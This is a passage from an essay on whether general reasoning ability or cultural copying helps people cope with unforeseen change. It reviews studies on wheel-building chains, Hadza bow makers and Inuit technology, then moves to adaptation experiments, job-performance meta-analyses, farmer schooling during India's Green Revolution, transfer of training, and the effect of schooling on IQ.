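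Other critics questioned the test. Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer. Participants who were unsure might have chosen it, and lost marks, because they expected the three answers to come up equally often. This would have lowered scores at every point in the chain, so it would not obviously hide a rise. But when Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel and used longer tests without that option, understanding did increase along the chains.

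Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the test of paired wheels rose only slightly and had no clear relation to speed. The researchers also marked each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The marks rose from the first person to the fourth and correlated with wheel speed. The researchers concluded that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

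That criticism is fair, but the new measure has a problem too. Participants read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so some of the better theories later in the chain may have been copied. Speed and theories also both improved along the chain, but that doesn't show that either caused the other.

Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the task resembles making a tool. Participants set the weights on a computer and never touched the wheel, whereas a person who makes bows has handled wood since childhood. Many participants were surprised to find a real wheel in front of them.

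Derex and Boyd reply to Osiurak's wider theory in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*. They argue that a technology can improve without any improvement in individual understanding, and deny ever having claimed that reasoning plays no part. They add that even if one person could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and skins, the kayak would be useless without warm clothes and a harpoon, and nobody has time to invent everything. This argument is stronger than the one from flat test scores, because it would hold even if people understood each tool perfectly.

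The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, finds both sides vague. Osiurak and his colleagues do not make clear how technical reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning about physical things. Their opponents treat copying as seeing a behaviour and producing a matching one, without explaining what happens in the mind in between. Until both positions are clearer, an experiment that finds "some understanding" can fit either of them.

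### What Hadza men know about their bows

Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied the dispute outside the laboratory, among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt with bows they make themselves. Harris and Wood lived with the Hadza for several months and interviewed skilled bow makers about the trade-offs in a bow's design. A thicker bow, for example, can shoot harder but is under more strain and more likely to break. They then compared the bow makers' answers with engineering research.

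The bow makers only partly understood the mechanics, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) and other reports of the study. Men become better at making bows with age, but the older men knew no more about causes than the younger ones, and men with more causal knowledge did not make better bows. However, Harris thought that some important features of the bows and arrows were more likely to involve causal knowledge, and the researchers suggested that the two niche theories might both be partly right.

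Nearly all Hadza men are good bow makers by early adulthood, so differences in skill may have been too small to reveal a link with knowledge. An interview can also miss practical knowledge that a man has never put into words. And the study tested people who inherited a good design, who may understand it less well than the inventors of its features did, just as a driver may understand a gearbox less well than the engineers who designed it.

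Even so, the result is evidence against any theory that people must understand a tool to keep making it well. Understanding might matter more if the usual wood disappeared and the bow makers had to adapt the design to a different wood.

### New to one person and new to everyone

Cooper Creek was an unforeseen environment for Burke, since nobody in Melbourne had prepared him for it, but it was home to the Yandruwandha. Where local people already know how to live, a newcomer's best strategy is usually to ask and copy them, and insisting on working everything out alone is a poor use of general ability. Some judgment still helps, since Amundsen had to recognise that the Inuit knew more than he did about living in the Arctic. Burke needed the same insight, and his failure to act on it looks more like a bad thinking disposition than a lack of brainpower.

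These explorers therefore show that reasoning is a poor substitute for knowledge that other people already have, but not how useful it is when nobody has that knowledge. The first people to move into the Arctic had no Inuit to teach them. They could bring routines from slightly warmer country, but somebody had to adapt them to the cold.

The case of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is closer to this second test. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older members, and custom required survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years the group lacked kayaks, bows and the best kind of fishing spear. They remembered these tools but could not make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing skills, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

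This is better evidence against relying on reasoning than Franklin's disaster, because the survivors knew the country, knew what they were trying to make, and had decades to try. Lack of materials cannot have been the main obstacle, since the newcomers managed to make the tools there. But the group had few people to experiment and little food to spare for failures. Some of them survived those forty years with what they had left.

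A case from West Greenland turned out better. Inuit hunters there threw their harpoons while paddling hard at the prey. When guns arrived, a kayak would veer off course before the hunter could pick up his gun and aim, and the elders couldn't advise him because none of them had ever fired a gun from a kayak. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat. When that failed, he fixed a wooden plate to the stern, copying the rudders of European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters imitated him with even cruder rudders, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment. These kept the kayaks straight, and over the next fifty years other hunters gradually improved them into a proper keel.

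Boyd and colleagues use this story to show, correctly, how much innovation owes to copying and luck. But Reimer also identified the problem, looked for possible solutions, and borrowed an idea from a different kind of boat. The younger hunters, who copied him imperfectly, would otherwise have had nothing to copy. The story supports the earlier suggestion that a society may need only a few people who can find a first answer, as long as others recognise its value.

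In an environment that is new to everyone, what people pass on may also matter as much as how they find it. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes an experiment in which people fished with different baits and left messages for the next person in a chain of six. In some chains, each bait kept catching the same fish. People in these chains mostly passed on which bait to use, and their results improved. In other chains, the link between bait and fish changed from one person to the next. Messages in these chains shifted towards advice on which fish to aim for. That advice stayed useful after the change, but results did not improve over the six generations. Many people still passed on advice about bait. Their baits had worked reliably throughout their turn, and they could not have known that the next person's would work differently.

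## Do people with more general ability cope better when conditions change?

The stories of explorers cannot isolate the effect of general ability, because nobody measured it and the expeditions differed in many other ways. In a laboratory, psychologists can measure people's ability, give everyone the same task, and then change it without warning. Economists have looked for similar evidence on farms, where new seeds or changes in prices sometimes make old methods obsolete.

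### Changing the rules without warning

LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000), in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, asked 73 undergraduates to make decisions on 75 problems during a three-hour computer simulation. The rules that determined the right decision changed after problem 25 and again after problem 50, and nobody told the students. The researchers compared the students' decisions with their cognitive ability and with two personality traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness.

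Before the first change, only cognitive ability affected how well students made decisions, and those with more of it did better. Its effect grew after the changes. Students who were more open to experience also did better once the rules had changed, while more conscientious students did worse, which surprised the researchers. The disadvantage came from the dependability side of conscientiousness (order, dutifulness and deliberation), not from self-discipline or the desire to achieve.

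A dutiful person may go on applying a rule after it has stopped working. The result for deliberation is harder to explain, because someone who thinks carefully before acting should notice more. Perhaps the deliberate students had put more thought into the old rules and were slower to give them up. The result may also be due to chance, since in a sample of 73, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.5.

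A later experiment with 73 teams makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance. In *Team adaptation and postchange performance* (2003), LePine found that members' traits did not explain how well teams did before an unforeseen change. After the change, teams did better if their members had more cognitive ability, were more open and more eager to achieve, and were less dependable. These teams seem to have done better because they changed who did what.

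### Why the ablest can lose most

*General mental ability and two types of adaptation* (Lang and Bliese, 2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Participants worked on a complex decision-making simulation that became harder partway through. Lang and Bliese separated each person's general level of performance from how fast they improved before the change, how much their performance fell at the change, and how fast it recovered afterwards. Lang and Bliese found that performance fell more for people with more general mental ability. They found no evidence that ability was related to the speed of recovery.

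Much of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose Ana and Ben play a game whose rules change halfway through, and Ana has more general ability. Their invented scores are as follows.

| | Before the change | Just after it | After more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| Ben | 50 | 45 | 60 |

Ana loses 20 points at the change and Ben loses 5, so a researcher who measured the fall would conclude that ability made it larger. But Ana still scores more than Ben at every stage, so a researcher who compared scores after the change would conclude that ability helped. Both would be right. Ana lost more because she had learned more about the old game, and so more of what she knew became useless. Someone who had guessed throughout would have lost nothing, so a small loss doesn't necessarily show adaptability.

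This does not explain everything, because Ana's lead shrinks from 30 points to 15, whereas LePine and his colleagues found that the effect of ability grew. The students in their experiment had only 25 problems to learn the first set of rules. If the ablest students did not yet have a large lead, they had little of it to lose, and it could grow as they worked out the new rules. The two tasks also changed in different ways. When rules change, people can gain by noticing the change and looking for new rules, but a task that only gets harder may offer nothing new to discover.

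The larger falls may also be due to choking, or performing worse than expected. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type* proposes that the relationship between ability and adaptation depends on the type of goal people are pursuing, and that this relationship may shift as they get used to unexpected changes. For example, someone trying to beat a target score might panic when her score collapses, while someone trying to find out how the game works might learn from it.

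The argument from an unpredictable future usually depends more on the level people reach after a change than on how far they fall. A parent would rather have a child like Ana, who scores 60 points and then 75 after the change, than one like Ben. But the fall can matter too. If Ana had taken out a mortgage she could repay only while scoring 80, she could be in more trouble than Ben, even though she would still be better at the game.

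### The average over many studies

In *How Important Is Cognitive Ability When Adapting to Changes?*, Lukasz Stasielowicz (2020) combined 133 correlations between cognitive ability and adaptation, based on almost 38,000 people. The average correlation was 0.21. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average cognitive ability would be above average at adapting, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

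The correlation was 0.25 when researchers scored performance objectively, but only 0.11 when they relied on people's opinions of how well they or their colleagues had adapted. These raters may be thinking of willingness or good humour, which help when an office changes its software but don't show that someone has mastered it. In tasks that kept changing a great deal, the correlation was 0.31. Ability also appeared to matter more than the personality traits, including openness, that other researchers had examined in the same way.

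These figures support the claim that general ability helps when conditions change, but the effect is modest, and there is some doubt about why it helps. People who were better at a task before it changed will often be better at it afterwards, even if they adapt no better than others, so a correlation between general ability and performance after the change partly reflects the lead they already had.

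Laboratory changes are also fairly easy to adapt to. Experimenters choose new rules that people can learn in an hour or two, and usually give them some feedback, whereas Wills had neither advantage when he was living on nardoo.

### When expertise becomes a handicap

The larger falls in performance in Lang and Bliese's experiment could mean that specific knowledge does harm in an environment it does not fit. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested this in 1989 with the card game bridge. Experts and novices played against a computer that sometimes altered the game. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits, while others affected the game's deep structure.

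In each round of bridge, the four players normally play one card each, and whoever wins the round leads the next. Good players plan several rounds ahead on that basis. In Sternberg's later descriptions of the experiment, the deep change gave the lead to whoever had played the lowest card, which would upset most of these plans. *Expertise as mental set* describes the change as one to the bidding, the auction before play. In both accounts, the deep change disrupted experts more than novices, who had fewer plans. Renaming the suits caused much less trouble, because the experts' strategies still worked once they had learned the new names.

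This comparison separates two meanings of a "new" environment. Four unfamiliar suits make the cards look different but hardly change which actions win, whereas a new rule about who leads changes what every player should do, even though nobody can see the difference until somebody plays a card.

Similar cases occur in real professions. *Expertise as mental set* mentions a study of accountants who had just read about a tax law that ruled out some standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly. The experts had presumably claimed such deductions so often that they no longer checked whether they were allowed to.

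The article's own experiments gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with each of them. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan easily thinks of "home", which goes with "plate" and "broken" but not with "shot". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on sets with a misleading baseball answer, because their knowledge kept them searching among baseball words.

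Chess players also miss good moves when a familiar one is available. In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), researchers gave them positions that they could win by a well-known method or more quickly by a less familiar one. Even experts often found the familiar solution and missed the faster one, though they could find the faster one when the familiar one was unavailable. When the familiar solution was available, they performed about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill. But stronger experts were less affected, and the best players were hardly affected.

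So people do not become steadily more rigid as they gain expertise. A moderately good player may know the standard method and little else, while a grandmaster knows many methods and can tell when one does not apply. When the rules change, an expert's play can also decline more than a novice's and still be better, as happened with Ana.

These findings alter one premise of the argument from an unpredictable future, that specific knowledge helps only in the environments it fits. In other environments, it can sometimes do harm as well as fail to help. The delivery driver who had memorised routes through Leeds needed more than a 0.6 chance of being sent there to do better than he would by reading maps, assuming he would deliver nothing elsewhere. If he confidently took wrong turnings in other towns and did damage equal to losing 2 parcels an hour, he would need a chance of more than about 0.67.

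### Test scores and performance at work

Much more evidence links general ability to performance in ordinary jobs. For years, the usual figure for the correlation between scores on tests of general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated it in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), a review of 85 years of research. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

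Both figures are estimates of the correlation researchers would find under ideal conditions. The raw correlations are much smaller, and researchers adjust them upward in two steps.

The first step corrects for errors in measuring performance. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. If their ratings correlate at 0.6, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of 0.6. A raw correlation of 0.16 then becomes about 0.21.

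The second step, which caused the dispute, corrects for range restriction. Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but they can rate only the people they hire. If they hired people with high scores, the employees' scores are more alike than the applicants' were, which lowers the correlation. Similarly, height would matter less to success among professional basketball players than among people in general, because nearly all the players are tall. If scores were one and a half times as spread out among applicants as among employees, the correlation of 0.21 would rise to about 0.30.

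Researchers often do not know how spread out the applicants' scores were. Earlier reviews estimated this from the minority of studies that reported it, and applied the same correction to the rest. Sackett and his colleagues objected that most studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had usually not used that test to hire them, so there was much less range restriction to correct.

If an employer hires the half of applicants with the highest scores on a cognitive ability test, the spread of test scores among those hired is 40% smaller than among all applicants. If the employer instead hires the half who do best in an interview, the spread is only 5% smaller, assuming the correlation of about 0.40 between interviews and cognitive ability that Roth and Huffcutt (2013) report.

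Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that this underestimates how much restriction there can be among existing employees. Many jobs require qualifications to apply, employers may use several methods that all favour able candidates, and some of the least successful employees leave. Other critics point out that employers have long used mental ability tests in hiring, so it is risky to assume that the employees in these studies had not taken one. They also object that the new estimate does not allow for differences in job complexity.

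A newer review, limited to studies from this century, produced an even lower estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) found a mean raw correlation of 0.16 across 153 samples and 40,740 people, which rose to 0.22 after corrections. The next table converts the three estimates into the chance that someone with an above-average test score performs above average at work, again assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

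| Review | Corrected correlation | Chance of above-average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and three colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023 | 0.22 | 57% |

The objection to applying one large correction to every study is convincing, and 0.51 now looks too high as an average. The correct average is less certain because the size of the correction depends on facts about hiring that many studies never recorded, though none of the estimates suggests that ability is irrelevant.

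Whatever the right figure is, it is only indirect evidence of how people cope with unpredictable changes, because employers prepare people for most of what a job involves. A supervisor who rated *New York Times* compositors in 1970 would have learned who could fit a picture and six typefaces onto a page, but not who would manage best with a computer in 1978. Ability may predict good ratings only because able people learn their routines sooner.

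Schmidt and Hunter's older research shows a more relevant pattern, in which the correlation between general ability and job performance rose from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. These figures all include the disputed correction, so they are probably too high, but their order is what one would expect if general ability mattered more where routines cover less of the work. The pattern still doesn't test how people handle novelty, because a complex job, such as a tax adviser's, may change little from year to year.

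### Schultz on disequilibrium

The American economist Theodore Schultz made the connection with change explicit in *The Value of the Ability to Deal with Disequilibria* (1975). Farmers are in equilibrium, in his sense, when they could not do better by using their land, labour or money differently. He thought traditional farming communities were usually close to equilibrium, because over many generations they had tried the options open to them and settled on methods that suited their soil and weather. A farmer there has little use for the ability to read, calculate and weigh evidence, because the routine is already about as good as it can be.

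When farmers get a new seed, their old sowing date, spacing and quantity of manure are probably wrong for it, and those who adjust them can make money. They have to notice the opportunity, judge correctly whether it is real, and act on it. Schultz argued that people differ in this ability and that education improves it. He also applied the idea to workers deciding whether to change jobs and to families deciding how to spend their time.

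This is close to the models in which individual learning is worthwhile only if the environment changes. A testable prediction follows that schooling should raise farmers' output more where conditions are changing than where they are stable.

*Farmer Education and Farm Efficiency* (Lockheed, Jamison and Lau, 1980) reviewed studies of farmers in low-income countries. It found that four years of schooling went with about 9.5% more output where farming was modernising, but only 1.3% more where it remained traditional. However, regions with modern farming also tend to have better roads, more shops selling fertiliser and perhaps better schools, and any of these could make schooling more valuable.

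In *Decision Making* (1974), Wallace Huffman studied only how corn farmers in the prosperous American Midwest adjusted their use of nitrogen fertiliser as it became cheaper around 1960. The lower price made it profitable to use more, and he found that farmers with more education moved faster towards the most profitable amount. Visits from government farming advisers had a similar effect, which suggests that advice can partly replace education.

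### New seeds in India

India's Green Revolution provided a larger test. From the mid-1960s, Indian farmers could buy new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more than the old ones if they got enough water and fertiliser. A farmer who grew them like the old varieties would lose much of the extra yield. The seeds also suited some districts much better than others, mainly because soil, climate and irrigation differed.

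Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig used these differences in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (1996). They had surveys of about 4,100 rural households from 1968 to 1971, and a 1982 survey that covered many of the same families. This let them test whether schooling became more profitable over that period, and whether it did so most in the districts where farming technology advanced fastest.

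The reasoning behind this design is easier to follow with invented profits for four families.

| | Profit in 1971 | Profit in 1982 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow district, no schooling | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Slow district, primary schooling | 1,050 | 1,150 | 100 |
| Fast district, no schooling | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Fast district, primary schooling | 1,050 | 1,700 | 650 |

In both districts, the family with schooling earns more than the family without it in both 1971 and 1982, but that could be because it inherited better land. Comparing each family's 1982 profit with its 1971 profit removes any advantage that stayed the same. Schooling adds nothing to the gain in the slow district and 150 in the fast one.

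Foster and Rosenzweig found this kind of pattern in the real data. The return to primary schooling rose during the period, particularly in areas with the fastest technical change. Families also put more into their children's schooling where technology was advancing quickly, even after allowing for changes in wealth, wages and the availability of schools.

This is better evidence for Schultz's idea than a comparison of modern and traditional regions, because how well the seeds suited an area depended largely on soil and climate, which farmers did not choose. It also concerns a change that lasted years and affected people's livelihoods, unlike a three-hour simulation.

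### Does schooling stand for general ability here?

None of these farmers took an intelligence test for the study, so their schooling has to serve as a proxy for whatever helped them, and it could do so in several ways.

Primary school may have taught skills that helped directly. A farmer who can read the instructions on a bag of fertiliser and work out how much a smaller field needs will make fewer expensive mistakes. Reading and arithmetic count as general abilities, although people have to learn them. If this explanation is right, the results are evidence that general ability is valuable and that schools can teach it.

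Schooling may instead be a sign of abilities that people already had. Abler children might have stayed in school longer and later learned to use the new seeds faster. Comparing each family with its own past removes any advantage that stays constant, but if ability became more valuable when the seeds arrived, the gain would still appear to come from schooling. The results would then still be evidence that general ability helps people cope with change, but they would not show that more schooling increases that ability.

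A third possibility, which would weaken both claims, is that educated farmers may have had richer relatives, easier access to credit or more attention from government advisers. These advantages help a family buy fertiliser and survive a failed experiment, and they would also have become more valuable with the new seeds. Researchers can adjust for land and wealth, but surveys rarely record who would lend a farmer money after a bad harvest.

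The first explanation probably accounts for part of the effect, since being able to read and calculate very likely helps someone adopt a new technology. It is unclear how large that part is.

The plant breeders who developed the new seeds knew roughly how to grow them, so farmers had advice that the first people to settle the Arctic did not. Farmers could also learn from one another. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (1995), Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers made more money from the new seeds as they and their neighbours gained experience with them. A farmer with no schooling could therefore watch the fields next door for a few seasons and copy what worked. An educated neighbour's advantage would then probably shrink until the next new seed arrived.

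## Can education supply general abilities, and do they outlast specific skills?

Farmers who had been to primary school profited more from India's new seeds, but perhaps only because the more able children had stayed at school longer. Whether schools can raise general ability depends on transfer, the effect of learning one thing on performance at another.

Transfer also determines how useful a skill is once it is obsolete. When the *New York Times* stopped using metal type, its printers' practice was useful only as far as it had improved their other abilities. Schools face the same problem because pupils cannot practise for an environment that nobody foresees. Anything that prepares them for it has to transfer from something else they have learned.

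Psychologists call transfer near if the two tasks are closely related and far if they have little in common. Someone who can use a Samsung phone soon learns to use an iPhone, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

### Marking words on a page

The theory of formal discipline, which Dewey rejected, predicts plenty of far transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice transferred even between tasks that look almost the same. They had people practise a clerical task, such as marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, until they were good at it. Before and after, they tested the same people on similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters.

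After practising marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, one person took 30% less time and made half as many errors. When marking other parts of speech, the same person took only 4% less time than before and made 50 errors instead of 15. Even small gains in speed may not come from practice on the first task, because eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no training in between, were 5 to 14% faster the second time.

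Where accuracy did improve, the two tasks usually had something obvious in common. After practising finding words containing *e* and *s*, people found a larger share of the words containing *s* and *p*, or *e* and *r*. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed these gains to "identical elements", such as looking for the letter *s*.

Several of these experiments had only one subject, and the tests before and after training were not equally hard. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and claimed to show only general tendencies. Marking verbs for a few hours is also very different from attending school for ten years.

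A much larger study, *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (*Nature*, 2025), found the same narrowness in a more useful skill. Banerjee, Duflo, Spelke and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could do complicated sums in their heads while selling, but they struggled with school-style sums that were no harder. The pattern was reversed among 471 schoolchildren who had never worked in a market, only 1% of whom could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved. Although arithmetic is useful almost everywhere, each group could use it mainly where they had learned it.

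### Chess, music and memory training

Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This could mean that chess makes people cleverer or that clever people take up chess. To find out which, Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which researchers taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory.

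Children who learned music gained 0.25 standard deviations (nearly 4 points on an IQ scale) more than children who did nothing new, but only 0.03 more than children who also started a new activity. For working-memory training, the advantage was 0.18 over children who did nothing new and 0.05 over those who started another activity. Much of the apparent benefit therefore probably came from the excitement of doing something new or from expecting to improve. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations, against either comparison group.

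Only one of the chess studies had given the comparison group another activity. A large English trial has since made the case for chess look even weaker. In *Chess in Schools* (2016), Jerrim and colleagues compared pupils aged nine and ten in fifty schools, who had thirty hours of chess lessons, with pupils of the same age in fifty other schools, who had none. A year later, the two groups did equally well in mathematics.

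Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, then combined the reviews, adding video games and games that involve physical exercise. The data came from 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero when they counted only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' preference for positive results.

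They also found no sign that one kind of training worked better than another. Individual studies disagree, but they would even if every kind of training had the same effect. Gobet and Sala illustrate this with thirty invented studies of the correlation between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The true correlation was 0.33 in all of them. Because the samples were small, the results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and a reader could easily have come up with a theory to explain the differences.

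Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist. This reasonably summarises the training programmes they reviewed, but those programmes are short compared with a childhood at school. Their finding on music is also disputed. Bigand and Tillmann reanalysed the data from Sala and Gobet's *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020) and argued that a small benefit remained.

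A German school experiment provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2025) randomly selected children aged six and seven to train their working memory as part of ordinary school teaching. The trained children improved in working memory, and also in geometry, fluid intelligence and impulse control. Berger and colleagues reported in a 2020 version of the paper that these wider gains became fully visible only after 12 or 13 months. Three to four years after the training, the children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

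If a better memory helps a child follow lessons, the benefits could build up slowly, as in the model where growth in one mental ability promotes growth in others. Most training studies end too soon to detect this. But one positive trial cannot outweigh several hundred samples, and programmes that look good in one trial often do worse in the next. Other researchers need to repeat the experiment with children of the same age and follow them for the same length of time.

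### What a year of school does to test scores

Schooling is a much larger intervention than a course of memory exercises, but researchers can rarely assign extra schooling at random. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore combines studies that approximate an experiment in three ways, with more than 600,000 participants.

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
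|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test scores who then spent more or less time in education | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People who left school before or after a rise in the leaving age | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children born just before or after the date that decides when they start school | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but some districts did so earlier than others. Whether a boy got the extra schooling therefore depended largely on where and when he was born. Nearly all young men later took an intelligence test for military service, and each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 points.

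Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school differ by a year of school but hardly at all in age. Comparing them gives the largest estimate, partly because many of the tests covered what schools teach. Scores on reading, arithmetic and science tests rose by 6.2 points per year of school, while scores on other tests rose by only 3.8. Nobody has followed these children into adulthood to see whether the difference lasts.

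For people affected by a rise in the school-leaving age, the benefit of extra education showed no sign of fading by around age 70. Among people with the same earlier test scores, the benefit shrank from about 2.2 IQ points per year of education at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. Multiplying these figures by twelve would not give a reliable total for twelve years of school, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no good evidence on whether the gains from successive years add up.

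Comparing people with the same earlier scores can also overstate the effect of education, because test scores contain error. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one had a lucky day and would usually score 105, while the other had a bad day and would usually score 115. The second is more likely to go to university, and at 34 she will probably still be ahead. A researcher who treats them as equals at ten will credit the university with the difference. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for such errors in a British study. They also allowed for the adult test being too easy to distinguish between the most able people. They estimated a gain of 0.4 points per year of higher education, compared with about 1 point in typical earlier studies.

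Their correction does not affect the studies of school-leaving ages, which are the best evidence that schooling raises adults' scores. A genetic study, *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, gives a similar estimate of about 2.4 points per year of education. It compares people with more or fewer of the gene variants associated with staying in education, but some of those variants may affect intelligence directly, so this evidence is weaker.

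### Does schooling raise g?

Higher scores could mean that pupils have become more able in general or that they have learned several separate skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using data from 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. The participants took ten different tests at about age 70.

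If education raised g, people with more schooling should do better on every test, in proportion to how strongly that test correlates with g. The data better fitted a model in which education had no effect on g but directly improved scores on seven of the ten tests. The largest improvement was in remembering a story. In the other three tests, people had to hold digits, letters or positions in mind, so these tests mostly measured working memory.

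All the models fitted fairly well, though, and people who stay at school longer may differ in ways that a test at age 11 does not measure. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob reviewed could not help settle the question, because they reported scores on individual tests rather than g.

The argument from an unpredictable future does not depend on g, and the seven tests with improved scores covered a wide range of tasks, including reasoning about patterns, assembling blocks and copying symbols quickly. It matters more whether the improvements extend to things nobody taught.

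Some recent work suggests that education can supply general abilities. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in school-leaving ages and people's performance in a video game to conclude that schooling improves wayfinding. Schools rarely teach wayfinding, although they do teach children to read maps and diagrams. In *Assigned vs. observed relative age* (2026), the youngest third-graders outscored the oldest second-graders on every cognitive measure. The extra year of school could explain this, but very young pupils may have started early because they were unusually able.

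Columbia Public Health reports a study of Indonesian families in which people with more schooling than their siblings had better abstract reasoning and number skills decades later. Siblings share parents and a home, but those who stayed in school longer may already have been more able.

If education produces lasting gains, they do not seem to show up in the brain's structure. Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) found no effect of the extra year in later brain scans. This is weak evidence about ability, because people can keep knowledge and skills without any difference that a scanner can detect. But it does count against the idea that schooling works by enlarging the brain.

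### Teaching rules

The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues thought that Thorndike's followers had become too pessimistic. In *Teaching Reasoning* (1987), they reviewed experiments on teaching rules that apply to many subjects, such as the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones. This rule explains why a second visit to a restaurant often disappoints after a superb first meal. The first meal was a sample of one, and diners tend to return when that meal was unusually good.

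Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers in a short session, using a general explanation, worked examples or both. All three methods led people to reason statistically more often about everyday problems, and using both worked best. Examples from one field helped as much with problems from other fields as with problems from the same field.

These people took the test in the same room as the lesson, which may have reminded them to use the rule. The researchers therefore telephoned students on a statistics course for what seemed to be a survey about sport. Students called at the end of the course gave more and better statistical answers than those called at the beginning. Later, Fong and Nisbett (1991) found that after two weeks, people did better in the field their examples had come from than in another field, but still outperformed untrained people in both.

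Other rules are harder to teach. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986) found that a university course in logic hardly improved students' ability to test a statement of the form "if *p*, then *q*". Nisbett's group thought that people already roughly understand some rules, such as the rule about samples, and that teaching works when it builds on this understanding. Graduate training followed the same pattern. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) found that psychology and medical students improved at statistical reasoning about everyday life, while chemistry students did not. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with variation between people, whereas chemists can often expect two samples of a pure substance to behave alike.

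Stanovich argues in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* that probability theory, logic and scientific inference are cultural discoveries. If so, people have to learn them from others, and they can be general abilities as well as learned knowledge.

### Teaching dispositions

Knowing a rule is little use to someone who never thinks to apply it. Baron describes several attempts to teach pupils to look for alternatives and for evidence against their first idea. In one, the psychologist Otto Selz gave children aged 11 to 13 two hours of practice at filling in missing words in stories. They had to check each possible word against everything the story required and explain why it did or did not fit. Their scores improved about as much on word order, analogies and number series as on missing words, a kind of transfer that memory training seldom produces.

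Perkins's sixteen-session course for high-school students almost doubled the number of arguments they gave for the other side of a question. At a school for children with reading difficulties, Gaskins and Baron spent eight months teaching pupils to take time to think, consider alternatives and keep at a task. According to their teachers, these pupils changed considerably, while a comparison group hardly changed. The trained pupils also took longer over unfamiliar laboratory tasks. When they moved to other schools, their new teachers' ratings of their work showed only a weak benefit.

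Such studies usually prompt people to think carefully, either in the lesson or in the test. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) hid the connection between the two. They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is right. The students also worked on a business case in another course, some before the training and some after. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the obvious first idea. The result is promising, but the training and the test were only weeks apart, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for decades.

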